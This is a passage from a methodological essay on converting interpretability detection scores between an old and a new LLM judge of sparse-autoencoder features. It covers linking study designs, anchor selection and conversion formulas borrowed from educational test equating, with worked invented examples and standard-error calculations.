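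Chen also compared Jev with GPT-4 on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. Jev scored higher, 0.197 to 0.160, but about three-quarters of its lead came from predicting which passages were more active overall, and the rest from finding the right tokens within them. GPT-4 was slightly ahead on rank correlation, 0.083 to 0.074, though that difference could be chance. Converting one judge's scores to the other's scale would therefore treat two different skills as the same one.

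*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes an extreme case. An explainer could write explanations in a code that people can't interpret, and a simulator that shared the code would still score them highly. A replacement simulator from another model family might score the same explanations at chance. Each score would correctly measure how useful the explanations were to the simulator that gave the score.

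Defining quality without reference to a reader avoids this conclusion. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats evaluation as a function of the network, a dataset and the explanation, with no term for the judge. The function measures how faithfully the explanation describes the neuron. If this faithfulness is what scores are meant to measure, two judges are imperfect instruments for the same quantity, and converting between their scores makes sense.

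Existing scores can be high even when an explanation is far from faithful to the neuron. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) gives the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong, but a test on five top-activating passages and five random ones will probably contain no "2001", so the explanation can get a perfect score. The study also tested how well 300 of the highest-scoring GPT-4 explanations picked out the text that activates each neuron. F1, which penalizes both missed activations and false alarms, averaged only 0.56 and had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's own scores. Testing only high-scoring explanations would weaken any correlation, but it doesn't explain the low average.

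The case against equating is therefore sound. A new judge's detection scores can't replace the old judge's for every purpose, and a group that continues its series with the new judge should not claim they can.

### What a weaker link can support

Testing organisations publish many links between scores that do not meet the requirements for equating. The best known is the concordance between the SAT and the ACT, the two main American college admission tests. Universities use it to compare applicants, although the tests differ in content and the conversion differs between men and women. Moses attributes much of that difference to the tests' different weighting of mathematics, which made up half of one SAT total and a quarter of the corresponding ACT total. Such a link is valid for the group that supplied the data, and anyone applying it to another group has to check it first.

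Neil Dorans proposed a minimum correlation of 0.866 for a concordance, the point at which knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other. For linear alignment, Moses calculates that the same reduction requires a correlation of 0.875. Jin and colleagues scored five SAE training methods with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. The two judges' scores met both thresholds for four of the methods, but for OrtSAE the correlation was only 0.81. A high correlation is a weak safeguard, however, because when two judges score the same passages, an unrepresentative draw affects both of them. Their scores can then correlate highly even though neither judge would give similar scores on a fresh draw.

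Group means are easier to compare than individual scores and avoid the worst of the equity problem, because random errors largely cancel over many features. Systematic error remains. Suppose the new judge's reliability is 0.9 and the old judge's is 0.6, and an alignment has given both sets of scores a standard deviation of 0.10. A feature whose quality is one standard deviation above average will score about 0.095 above the mean with the new judge but 0.077 with the old one, so the alignment overstates that feature's advantage by about 0.017. For an SAE whose average feature is only 0.2 standard deviations better than those used to estimate the conversion, the overstatement is about 0.003.

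Converting average scores still requires population invariance, which a high correlation doesn't guarantee. Moses and Dorans examined such conversions for American school districts and found that they differed between states even where the district averages correlated at 0.98 or more.

GPT-5's mean scores for SAEs were lower than GPT-5-mini's by 0.0045 on average across the five methods. Adding 0.0045 to each method's GPT-5 mean would bring it within 0.0044 of its GPT-5-mini mean. That is accurate enough to show that TopK trails the other methods by more than 0.03, but not to separate Batch TopK from OrtSAE, which were 0.0012 apart. The largest discrepancy amounts to about eight answers out of 1,920, so some of it may be chance. A claim about means can still hold after the judge changes if the difference between SAEs is large compared with how much the gap between the judges' scores varies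 across SAEs.

### Scores that don't need the explanation

Even a claim about means assumes that both judges' scores depend on the explanations. To see how well a scorer could do without them, Chen trained a small text model (22.7 million parameters) to predict activations. The training data were Neuronpedia's stored passages for 360 features of GPT-2 small, and the test used 100 other features. The model's average correlation was 0.526 with explanations and 0.438, or 83% as high, when it was trained without them.

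This is possible because most passages are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token in 91% of activating examples. A rule that predicts activation only on the middle token scored 0.716 on the test features, higher than both versions of the model.

The 83% does not mean that language-model judges owe 83% of their scores to such cues. Chen's model had been trained on these passages and could learn their layout, whereas an ordinary judge only receives a prompt. Nor did the version trained with explanations ignore them. It kept 31% of its score when Chen shuffled the explanations and 12% when they were blank, well short of the half that Chen had set in advance as the sign of a shortcut. (It had never seen a blank explanation in training, which makes the 12% hard to interpret.)

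The experiment does establish that a respectable score on these passages is not, by itself, evidence about the explanation. Two judges could both average 0.44, one by using the explanations and the other by exploiting the layout, and aligning their scores would hide that difference. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) studied models' explanations of their own answers and had already warned that a simulator's success doesn't reflect an explanation's quality if the simulator can guess the answer from the input alone.

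Real judges may differ in how they use cues. In Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted activating examples 24 percentage points less often when their middle token was unmarked. For Llama-3.1-70B the difference was 4 points, which could be chance. Examples with an unmarked middle token may be harder, but both judges saw the same ones. But when Chen rebuilt the tests so that the marks no longer hinted at the answer, Llama's score changed by only 0.001, so this judge apparently didn't need the cue in the original tests.

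Also running each judge without explanations would show how much the explanations add to its score. Suppose the old judge scores 0.70 with explanations and 0.52 without, and the new judge scores 0.76 and 0.60. The score with explanations has risen by 0.06, but the explanations' contribution has fallen from 0.18 to 0.16. A conversion fitted only to the scores with explanations would treat the change as a difference in scale and miss that fall.

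Agreement between judges can't replace this check. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. At matched settings, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of edits that preserved the claim's meaning, but changed it after only 31.9% of edits that should have mattered. The equivalent for interpretability is to paraphrase an explanation, which shouldn't change its score, and then to make it slightly wrong, which should lower the score. Shuffled explanations are a crude version of the second test. Changing "2000" to "2000 and 2001" would be a much harder test, provided some of the passages contain "2001".

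### Which requirements each use needs

A research group needs to convert scores only when it compares scores from different judges. If the new judge scores every SAE in a comparison, the group can rank the SAEs without converting any scores, though the ranking may differ from the old judge's.

Converting the new judge's scores can't restore the old judge's choice of top features, because an increasing function keeps the features in the new judge's order. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found the same limit in proposal review, where a single conversion couldn't recover the original order of items that had traded places. The choice must also be repeatable under one judge before comparing two judges is informative. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest requiring, across repeated draws, a reliability of at least 0.5 and an overlap between the lists of top features at least twice what chance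 would produce.

Equipercentile alignment almost guarantees that the same share of the jointly scored features passes under both judges, even if many of the passing features differ. Matching pass rates are therefore weak evidence that the pass threshold still selects the same features.

All four uses in the table need both judges to measure the same construct, and all need a symmetric conversion if old and new scores appear side by side. The other requirements vary by use.

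| Use | Reliability | Equity | Population invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of an SAE | Can be low for single features if there are many; should be similar for both judges if the SAE is unusually good or bad | Equal scores on average | Between the new SAE and those used for the conversion |
| Ranking of SAEs | High enough for the means to be precise compared with the gaps between SAEs | Equal scores on average | Across all the SAEs ranked, unless one judge scored them all |
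| Choice of top features | High for single features, including on fresh passages | Equal score distributions among the best features, if the list mixes judges | Across kinds of feature, if the list mixes judges |
| Pass threshold | High and equal for features near the threshold | Equal chances of passing at every level of quality | Across kinds of feature, especially near the threshold |

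## Designing the study that links the old judge to the new one

Relating two judges' scales requires a linking study, which collects scores from both. Nobody appears to have published one for interpretability scores. The designs below come from educational testing, and most of the evidence on choosing anchors comes from studies of language models that judge research proposals and conversations.

In an invented example, a research group has its old judge's detection scores for 200 features of one SAE. Each feature has one explanation and 100 passages, half of them activating, so accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal. The group gives the new judge the same explanations and passages. It has also trained a newer SAE, which only the new judge has scored.

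| Invented data | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE, mean score | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Original SAE, standard deviation across features | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Newer SAE, mean score | none | 0.82 |

The correlation between the two judges' scores for the 200 features is 0.85.

The group would report a rise from 0.74 to 0.82 if it didn't have the new judge's scores for the original SAE. Those scores let it attribute 0.06 of the rise to the change of judge, which leaves 0.02 as a possible difference between the SAEs.

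### Three ways to collect the scores

In a single-group design, the same test takers take both tests. For judges, this means that both score the same features with the same explanations and passages, as in the invented example. Moses notes that the design needs relatively few test takers, but that people may tire or learn from the first test. Testing organisations can allow for this by giving half the group the tests in the opposite order. Scoring a feature doesn't change it, and a judge that starts each call afresh retains nothing from earlier calls, so the order in which the judges score doesn't matter. The order of passages within a prompt may still matter. Delphi shows the judge five passages at a time, and the judge's answer to one could influence its answer to the next, so both judges should get the same batches in the same order.

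In an equivalent-groups design, researchers divide the features at random and each judge scores one half. The explanations in the two halves should be about equally good, so the difference between the mean scores estimates the effect of the judge. Testing organisations usually alternate the two forms of a test as they hand them out, which makes the groups more alike than simple random assignment would. Researchers could get a similar benefit by sorting the features by how often they activate and assigning them to the judges alternately. But each feature gets only one score, so the design can't show how well the judges' scores correlate or which features they disagree about.

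An equivalent-groups design can link the two judges even if the explanations the old judge scored have been lost. If a team still has the old judge's scores for a random sample of features, it can draw another random sample from the same SAE, write explanations by the same procedure, and have the new judge score them. This works only if the old explainer is still available, because otherwise a change in the explanations would look like an effect of the judge.

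The third design, non-equivalent groups with an anchor test, is for groups that differ in ability. Each group takes a different test, and both also take a shared anchor test that measures the difference between them. The features of an old and a new SAE are two such groups, and a third judge could serve as the anchor test. For example, a team that has run a small open-weight model alongside its old judge for years can run the same model on the new SAE to estimate how much the two sets of features differ. It can then attribute the rest of the gap between the old and new judges' mean scores to the judges. This design needs no anchor set, because no feature needs a score from both the old and the new judge.

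The weakness of this design is that it assumes the small model's scores relate to the old judge's scores in the same way for the new SAE as they did for the old one, which can't be tested with the data. The assumption is safer if the anchor resembles the tests it connects. Moses repeats a long-standing recommendation that an anchor test should have at least 20 questions, or 20% as many as the full test. Passages correspond to questions here, so this is a guide to the number of passages per feature, not the number of features.

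Under good conditions, the anchor-test design can perform about as well as a single-group design. Tan, Ricker and Puhan (2010) found this in *Single- Versus Double-Scoring of Trend Responses in Trend Score Equating*. They suggest that the result was partly due to a large sample (792) and a correlation of 0.73 between anchor and total scores.

### How many features the study needs

The single-group design gives a more precise estimate of the mean shift, the difference between the judges' average scores. For $n$ features per judge, with standard deviations $s_x$ and $s_y$ and correlation $r$, the standard errors are

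$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{s_x^2+s_y^2-2r s_x s_y}{n}},\qquad SE_{\text{separate}}=\sqrt{\frac{s_x^2+s_y^2}{n}}$$

Features that are easy to explain tend to score well with both judges, so subtracting one judge's score from the other's removes most of this shared variation.

In the invented example, the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 0.053, so the standard error of the shift is 0.0037 and the 95% margin is about 0.007. If each judge scored a separate set of 200 features, the standard error would be 0.0091 and the margin about 0.018. To get the margin down to 0.01, the group needs 108 features if both judges score all of them, or about 630 per judge if they score separate sets.

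The 108 features are enough to estimate one overall shift. If the group divides its 200 features equally among four kinds, the margin for each kind is about 0.015, and the margin for the difference between two kinds is about 0.021. The study could then miss the difference if the new judge raises scores by 0.07 on features for code and 0.055 on features for common words. A group that wants a margin of 0.01 for every kind needs 108 features of each, or 432 in all.

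### Shared passages inflate the correlation

Part of the correlation of 0.85 comes from the shared passages, since an unusually hard set lowers both judges' scores.

With 100 passages per feature, sampling gives each judge's score a random error of about 0.04. Suppose that, in the invented example, the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5 because both judges score the same passages. These shared errors contribute 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0008 of the total covariance between the judges' scores, which is 0.85 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.0068. If each judge scored a separate sample of passages, the covariance would be 0.0060 and the correlation would fall from 0.85 to 0.75.

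Sharing passages between the judges makes the estimate of the mean shift more precise, and its standard error already accounts for the random choice of passages if the group drew them independently for each feature. But the correlation of 0.85 overstates how well the two judges' lists of top features would match on fresh passages. The overstatement could be much larger in real data, given how unreliable van der Ben and colleagues found detection scores to be when the passages changed.

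A group that has kept the judges' individual answers can measure the inflation without calling either judge again. It splits each feature's passages in half and correlates the two judges' scores on the same half. It then correlates the old judge's scores on one half with the new judge's scores on the other. With the invented figures, the correlation would be about 0.79 on the same half and 0.62 across halves. Both are below 0.85 because scores from 50 passages are noisier, and the first is higher than the second because both judges scored the same passages.

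### Regrading old answers

Testing organisations face a similar problem with essays and other written answers, because the raters change from year to year. In trend scoring, the new raters regrade a selection of the old answers. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, point out that the same issues arise when one automated scoring engine replaces another, even if the new one is only a revision of the old.

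Testing organisations often repeat some questions so that they can compare one year's test takers with the next year's. This is straightforward for multiple-choice questions because the answer key doesn't change. For written answers, lower marks on a repeated question could mean weaker answers or stricter raters. Tate (1999), in *A cautionary note on IRT-based linking of tests with polytomous items*, therefore argued that the usual linking method needs to be modified if raters may vary in severity or in how sharply they distinguish good answers from bad ones.

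*Investigating the Effectiveness of Equating Designs for Constructed-Response Tests in Large-Scale Assessments* (Kim, Walker and McHale, 2010) compared four designs on data from a large exam. Repeating written questions without regrading the old answers produced much more bias than any other design. Using a separate multiple-choice anchor test produced the second most bias. Repeating questions and regrading the old answers produced about the same error as an equivalent-groups design that also used regrading.

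*Equating of Mixed-Format Tests in Large-Scale Assessments* (2008) compared four designs for linking tests that mix multiple-choice and written questions. An anchor with only multiple-choice questions and a mixed anchor without regrading were both far more biased than a mixed anchor with regrading or a hybrid of the single-group and equivalent-groups designs. The hybrid had the smallest overall error.

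An organisation also cannot assume that a year's raters are uniformly strict or lenient. Yen, Ochieng and colleagues applied Tate's approach to a statewide reading and writing test in *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, with samples of about 1,200 students from one year and 2,000 from the next. Adjusting for the raters changed students' proficiency classifications. But the raters were not consistently stricter or more lenient across grades and subjects, so one correction for the whole test would not have worked.

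For interpretability scores, the stored explanations take the place of the old answers. If a group has kept its explanations, passages, prompts and old scores, the new judge can score the same material at any time. This gives a single-group design even after the provider has retired the old judge, because the old judge's scores already exist. The result for multiple-choice anchors is also a reason not to link two judges through a different kind of measure, such as a word-matching rule that needs no judge, though this is only an analogy.

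A link built from stored records can use only the old passages, with any faults they contain. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash has been retired, so nobody can find out how it would have scored on Chen's corrected versions of Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests. A research group should therefore look for such faults while it can still run the old judge.

### Choosing features by their old scores

A group that can't rescore everything has to choose a sample. Taking equal numbers of features from each level of the old scores, as testing organisations also do, represents the rare levels well but can create the appearance of a change where there is none.

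Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, showed that the way an organisation samples old answers can distort both the usual t-test and the rate of exact agreement. Donoghue and Sgammato then ran a large simulation. When the scoring had not changed, the t-test found changes far too often if the samples had equal numbers of answers from each score level, but not if they were in proportion to the original scores.

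If the sample contains too many features that the old judge scored highly, regression to the mean makes the new judge look stricter than it is. In the invented example, an old score of 0.94 is two standard deviations above average. Suppose the new judge had the same mean and standard deviation as the old one, and the two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.85. The new judge would still give the features that had scored 0.94 only 0.91 on average, because some of them got their old scores by luck. Features with very low scores would rise for the same reason, and in a representative sample the two effects cancel.

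Weighting the features back to their original proportions corrects the expected mean, but Donoghue and colleagues warn that the usual significance tests may still be wrong. To fix this, Donoghue and Sgammato use answers that the old raters scored twice. Among answers with the same first score, they compare the new raters' scores with the old raters' second scores. Chance error in the first score affects neither of the scores being compared, and the tests rarely found a difference where none existed under any of the sampling plans.

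A group that has stored its judges' answers can get the same protection by splitting the passages in half. It chooses features by the old judge's scores on one half and compares the two judges on the other. It still has to weight the features to estimate the mean shift for the whole SAE.

### Which features to include

The anchor set should cover the range of scores, since a conversion has to work for poor explanations as well as good ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, where Gemma 4 replaced Gemma 3 as a judge of research proposals, the old judge's scores for the anchors spanned only two points. A linear conversion fitted to 24 of the anchors had a slope of 2.5, and on other proposals it made the gap between the judges' mean scores many times larger.

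When fitted to 80 proposals from a more varied pool, the conversion still removed less than two-thirds of the gap in means in 77% of random draws. The gap was small, so even a modest error was a large fraction of it. The new judge was also stricter than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, and a larger sample can't change that.

Choosing anchors for contrast can distort the estimated mean shift between judges. The study's 48 anchors were 12 clean proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 natural ones. On these, Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations. On 220 proposals sampled without regard to their flaws, the difference was 0.11, and its confidence interval included zero. For an upgrade from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, the two sets of proposals gave almost the same shift. A research group should therefore estimate the mean shift from a representative sample, and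 use extra features from the extremes only to study the shape of the relationship between the two judges' scores.

The minimum size of an anchor set depends on its purpose. *Version Shift* puts it at about 24 stratified anchors for diagnosing what kind of change has occurred. In the invented example, however, 24 features would give the mean shift a margin of 0.02, which is as large as the possible difference between the two SAEs.

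Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, tested anchor sets of 8, 32 and 128 conversations. They converted judges' scores to match the distribution of human ratings, and measured the remaining mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the scores would have to move for the two distributions to coincide. It was about 0.70 without conversion. With their best method overall, the results on conversations outside the anchor set were:

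| Anchor set | 8 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Optimised on other judges | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

A well-chosen set of 32 conversations did as well as 128 random ones, but this criterion concerns only the distribution of scores. The same score conversions also brought the judges' distributions much closer together on a second dataset, which contained conversations with AI and human agents. Yet no judge was better at picking the more capable agent in that dataset than a rule that always chose the shorter conversation.

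The anchor set should also contain the kinds of features the conversion will apply to. Moses reports that some of the most serious problems in linking arise when an organisation estimates a link on one group and applies it to another. If the old judge is still running, the best protection is to have it score a sample of features from the newer SAE. The group in the invented example has not done this, so it doesn't know whether the shift of 0.06 applies to its newer SAE.

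Shuffled explanations, each paired with another feature's passages, show what each judge scores at chance. Suppose both judges average 0.50 on them in the invented example. The new judge then averages 0.06 higher on real explanations but no higher on shuffled ones, so subtracting 0.06 from every new score would make scores near chance too low. If one judge averaged well above 0.50 on the shuffled explanations, the group would have reason to suspect that the passages contain a cue to the right answer.

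The group should analyse the shuffled explanations separately. If their scores vary only by chance around 0.50, adding 50 of them to the 200 real ones would raise the correlation between the judges from 0.85 to about 0.90. The correlation would then be above Dorans's threshold of 0.866, even though the judges agreed no better about the real explanations.

### Changing only the judge

A group that buys access to a better model will often want to use it to write the explanations as well as judge them, and may improve the prompt at the same time. If the group makes all these changes at once, it can't tell which one changed the scores. It should first have the new judge score the old explanations with the old prompt, then change one thing at a time.

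The prompt needs particular care because a change in wording can affect one judge and not the other. In *Version Shift*, Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Paraphrasing the prompt raised the standard deviation of its scores from 0.31 to 0.53, while the scores of the previous version, 3.1, did not change. Adding a packet of facts unrelated to the proposal also narrowed the gap between the old and new judges by 0.11 to 0.17 standard deviations.

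A new judge may need a different prompt to perform best. The group can adopt one, but then has to rescore the anchor set with that prompt, because the link is between two combinations of judge and prompt.

### Anchors in model rankings

Research on language-model judges also uses "anchor" for a reference model that all other models are compared with. Comparing every pair of models takes many judgments, so popular benchmarks have a judge compare each model's answers with those of a single anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of anchor.

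One study tried 22 models as the anchor, the model that all the others are compared with, on a benchmark of 750 prompts. It used five judges and checked the resulting rankings against those from comparing all pairs. Models in the middle of the ranking made the best anchors. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rank correlation was 0.14 lower for the worst anchor than for the best. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model, which beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts. Those results gave no information about how the other models compared. The choice of anchor affected agreement with human rankings at least as much as the choice of judge.

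A strong anchor also makes the benchmark effectively smaller. A benchmark needs 617 comparisons in which two models get different results to detect that one model wins 55% of them. With o3 as the anchor, getting 617 such comparisons would take 1,372 prompts.

This advice doesn't suit an anchor set of features, because a set with only middling scores would leave the slope of the conversion poorly determined. (*Version Shift* cites Don-Yehiya and colleagues when it discusses the narrow range of its Gemma anchors, but they studied a different problem.) Passages are a closer parallel. A passage that both judges classify correctly whatever the explanation is like a prompt on which o3 always wins, because it reveals nothing about how the judges use explanations. A group could leave such passages out of a new series, but removing them from an existing one would change the test.

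### What to store

A file of feature scores is enough for an equivalent-groups comparison at best. For a single-group design after the old judge has gone, a research group needs to have kept:

- the exact explanations, and the name and version of the explainer
- the passages as the model's tokens, with the feature's activation at each one
- the full prompt, including worked examples, and the batches and order of the passages
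- the judge's raw output for every prompt, and the code that turned it into answers
- the judge's exact version, its settings, any random seeds and the date

With the raw output, the group can recalculate old scores if it finds a fault in the code or switches from accuracy to balanced accuracy. With the individual answers, it can also split the passages into halves and look for particular passages on which the judges differ. *Version Shift* is a good example of such a record. It released all 14,882 of its judge calls with model identifiers, seeds and raw outputs, and it recorded digital fingerprints of the prompts, settings and analysis code before each stage began.

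Some data can be collected only while the old judge is still running. This includes scores for shuffled explanations and for a sample of the newest SAE, but the most useful data is a second set of scores for the anchor set. In *Version Shift*, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the old and new judges' scores was 0.61 for Qwen and 0.51 for Gemma, while two runs of the same version reached only 0.68 to 0.82. Without the second run, a group would attribute ranking changes to the new judge that the old judge would also have produced when rerun.

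## Computing the conversion between the judges' scores

Once both judges have scored the same features, the conversion takes a few lines of arithmetic. The choice of formula matters little for typical features but a lot for badly explained ones. The formulas come from educational testing, and researchers have tried some of them on language models that grade essays or rate conversations. Nobody appears to have published a test of these formulas on interpretability scores.

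In the invented example, the original SAE's 200 features average 0.74 with the old judge (standard deviation 0.10) and 0.80 with the new one (standard deviation 0.08). The correlation between the two judges' scores is 0.85. The newer SAE averages 0.82 with the new judge.

### Mean, linear and regression conversions

A mean conversion subtracts the difference between the judges' averages from every new score. A linear conversion is the linear alignment described earlier, which also matches the spread. With the invented figures the two formulas are

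$$y_{\text{mean}} = x-0.06,\qquad y_{\text{linear}} = 0.74+1.25(x-0.80)$$

where 1.25 is the old judge's standard deviation divided by the new judge's. The newer SAE's 0.82 converts to 0.760 by the first formula and 0.765 by the second, so its apparent gain of 0.08 over the old 0.74 shrinks to 0.020 or 0.025. The linear figure is higher because the new judge's scores are less spread out, so the same difference between two SAEs counts for more.

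Regression gives a different conversion depending on which scores are predicted. Predicting old scores from new ones multiplies the linear conversion's slope of 1.25 by the correlation, which gives a slope of 1.06 and converts 0.82 to 0.761, a gain of 0.021. Predicting new scores from old ones and inverting the line gives a slope of 1.47, which converts 0.82 to 0.769. The linear conversion's slope is the geometric mean of these two slopes, and its line is the same in both directions.

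Regression is also the wrong tool for averages, because the random error it allows for in single scores mostly cancels over hundreds of features. Moses gives a linear formula for true scores, meaning the averages over endless repetitions. The formula multiplies each judge's standard deviation by the square root of that judge's reliability. In the invented example, if the choice of passages adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.04 to each judge's scores, the reliabilities are 0.84 and 0.75. The slope then rises from 1.25 to 1.32, and the newer SAE's score of 0.82 converts to 0.766. The correction for unreliability therefore raises the newer SAE's converted score slightly, while regression lowers it.

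Testing organisations often ignore differences that would disappear when they round the reported score. For scores with two decimals, that means differences of less than 0.005. By this standard, the choice of formula hardly matters for a score of 0.82, but it does matter for 0.64, which the mean conversion changes to 0.58 and the linear conversion to 0.54.

### Matching percentiles

An equipercentile conversion lets the relationship between the judges bend. If $F(x)$ is the share of features at or below $x$ with the new judge, and $G$ is the same function for the old judge, the conversion is

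$$e(x)=G^{-1}\big(F(x)\big)$$

The calculation has four steps:

1. For each new score, find its percentile rank, which is the share of features below it plus half the share exactly at it.
2. Find the old score with the same percentile rank, interpolating between neighbouring scores.
3. Smooth the result, or smooth the two distributions before the first step.
4. Convert each feature's score separately, then take the average.

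With 100 passages per feature, scores move in steps of 0.01. Suppose that in the invented example 178 features score below 0.90 with the new judge and 4 score exactly 0.90. The percentile rank of 0.90 is (178 + 2)/200, or 90%. With the old judge, 179 features score below 0.87 and 4 score exactly 0.87. If we treat those four as spread evenly between 0.865 and 0.875, the 90% point is a quarter of the way through that range, at 0.8675. The linear conversion gives 0.865, almost the same answer.

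The quartiles that Paulo and colleagues reported for detection are enough for a rough conversion on real interpretability scores. Claude Sonnet 3.5's quartiles of 0.58, 0.72 and 0.87 correspond to Llama 70B's 0.63, 0.74 and 0.85. A group that kept features above 0.85 with Llama would need to raise its cut-off to 0.87 with Claude to keep the same share. The conversion is close to a straight line between the quartiles, with a slope of about 0.79 from the first to the second and 0.73 from the second to the third.

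Step 4 matters because the conversion is nonlinear, so converting an SAE's mean score is not the same as averaging its converted scores. A group that has kept only the mean can't apply an equipercentile conversion correctly, because it needs the individual scores.

Smoothing matters because score distributions based on a few hundred features have gaps and bumps. Log-linear presmoothing fits a smooth distribution that keeps the mean, the standard deviation and as many other properties of the shape as the analyst chooses. Spline postsmoothing smooths the conversion itself. Moses warns that all smoothing introduces some bias while reducing random error, and that automated smoothing is risky if nobody looks at the plots.

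Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, compared 69 conversion methods on 1,000 real exams. They split each exam into two overlapping forms and checked every conversion against one computed from all the candidates, at least 5,000 per exam. Unsmoothed equipercentile conversion was less accurate on average than a smoothed version in all 60 scenarios, which used samples of 50 to 2,000 people per form. When the two groups of candidates had similar ability and each had at least 500 people, the best method without an item-level model was kernel smoothing, which replaces each score with a small bell curve. At 100 people or fewer, curves with only a few parameters did better. The differences between methods were often small. These exams used anchor questions and separate groups of candidates, so the sample sizes are only a loose guide for a study in which both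 judges score every feature.

### How the error grows away from the mean

A different sample of 200 features would have given a slightly different conversion. When both judges score all the features, the standard error of a linear conversion follows from a formula that Frederic Lord derived in 1950. Zeng (1991), in *Standard Errors of Linear Equating for the Single-Group Design*, gives it as

$$SE(x)=\sqrt{\frac{s_y^2}{n}\,(1-r)\left[2+(1+r)z^2\right]},\qquad z=\frac{x-\bar x}{s_x}$$

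The $z^2$ term comes from uncertainty about the slope. A small error in the slope has no effect at the mean and a growing effect further away, as the invented example illustrates:

| New judge's score | Standard deviations from the mean | Linear conversion | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | +2.5 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 0.96 | +2 | 0.940 | 0.008 |
| 0.82 | +0.25 | 0.765 | 0.004 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.740 | 0.004 |
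| 0.64 | −2 | 0.540 | 0.008 |
| 0.50 | −3.75 | 0.365 | 0.014 |

The formula assumes that the two sets of scores follow a bivariate normal distribution. Detection scores may well not, since good explanations cluster below 1 and poor ones spread down towards chance. Zeng tested the formula on similarly skewed scores from a licensing exam taken by 500 people, and compared it with the bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on random resamples of the data. About one standard deviation below the mean, the formula gave a standard error of 0.280 points and the bootstrap gave 0.315. Towards the top of the scale, the formula gave 0.377 and the bootstrap gave 0.320. So with scores skewed this way, the formula understates the standard error for weak explanations and overstates it for strong ones.

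The bootstrap can estimate the standard error of any of the conversions here. The group draws 200 features at random with replacement, keeping each feature's two scores together, recomputes the conversion, and repeats this 1,000 times. The standard error at a given score is the standard deviation of the 1,000 converted values. Zeng considered the bootstrap very time-consuming in 1991, but it now takes seconds for 200 features. The R package described in the *equate Package Vignette* computes bootstrap errors for linear, curved and equipercentile conversions.

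This standard error covers only the error from sampling features. Kolen and Brennan (2004) point out in *Standard Errors of Equating* that random error would disappear if the whole population were available. Even then, a straight line fitted to a curved relationship would be wrong, and so would a conversion computed on one SAE and applied to another where the two judges' scores are related differently.

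In the invented example, the new judge scored both SAEs, so the group can compare 0.82 with 0.80 directly, and the error of 0.004 in the mean shift does not affect the gain. The gain is still uncertain because it depends on which features were sampled. If the newer SAE's score also comes from 200 features with a standard deviation of 0.08, the gain of 0.02 has a standard error of 0.008 and a 95% margin of about 0.016, so it is only just distinguishable from zero. The group needs the conversion to compare the newer SAE with older ones that only the old judge scored. The error of 0.004 then applies to the newer SAE's converted score, in addition to the sampling error in the SAEs' own means.

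### Scores near chance

In the invented example, both judges average 0.50 on shuffled explanations, so a new score of 0.50 should convert to 0.50. The linear conversion gives 0.365, well below what the old judge would get by guessing. The error of 0.135 is more than nine times the standard error, so a larger sample wouldn't fix it. The line fits the features between about 0.64 and 0.96, but 0.50 is below that range, where there are almost no features. The mean conversion and regression also convert 0.50 to scores that are too low, 0.440 and 0.421.

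Real judges could produce the opposite error. Extending the lower segment of the rough conversion from Claude to Llama 70B turns a Claude score of 0.50 into a Llama 70B score of 0.57, which would make worthless explanations look slightly informative.

This hardly affects the mean score of an ordinary SAE, because so few of its features score near chance. But a linear conversion would make shuffled explanations, used as a control, appear to do worse than guessing, and would make an SAE with many poor explanations appear worse than it is.

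One remedy is to do the linear conversion on the logit scale, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, and transform the result back. Converted scores then stay between 0 and 1. A score of exactly 0 or 1 has an infinite logit, so it needs a small adjustment first. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, who relate human and model ratings on a logit scale, deal with a similar problem by adding a small constant such as 0.01 to each rating's probability. Benton and Carroll use a transformation that can be written as

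$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{x+0.1}{1.1-x}$$

where $x$ is the share of the available marks. It stays finite at both ends. In the version that converts scores from one form to the anchor questions and from there to the other form, linear conversion after this transformation was more accurate on average than ordinary linear conversion in all 60 of their scenarios.

But the lowest possible score on those exams was 0, while a judge that ignores the explanation gets 0.50. The logit conversion turns 0.50 into about 0.40 in the invented example, and Benton and Carroll's transformation turns it into about 0.39. To fix this, the group can start the scale at chance and use

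$$\ln\frac{x-0.5}{1-x}$$

A linear conversion on this scale maps 0.50 to 0.50 and 1 to 1. But scores at or below 0.50 are undefined on it, and with 100 passages about half of worthless explanations will score 0.50 or less by chance. Raising those scores to 0.50 would increase the average score of worthless explanations to about 0.52. Leaving scores below 0.50 unconverted avoids this increase.

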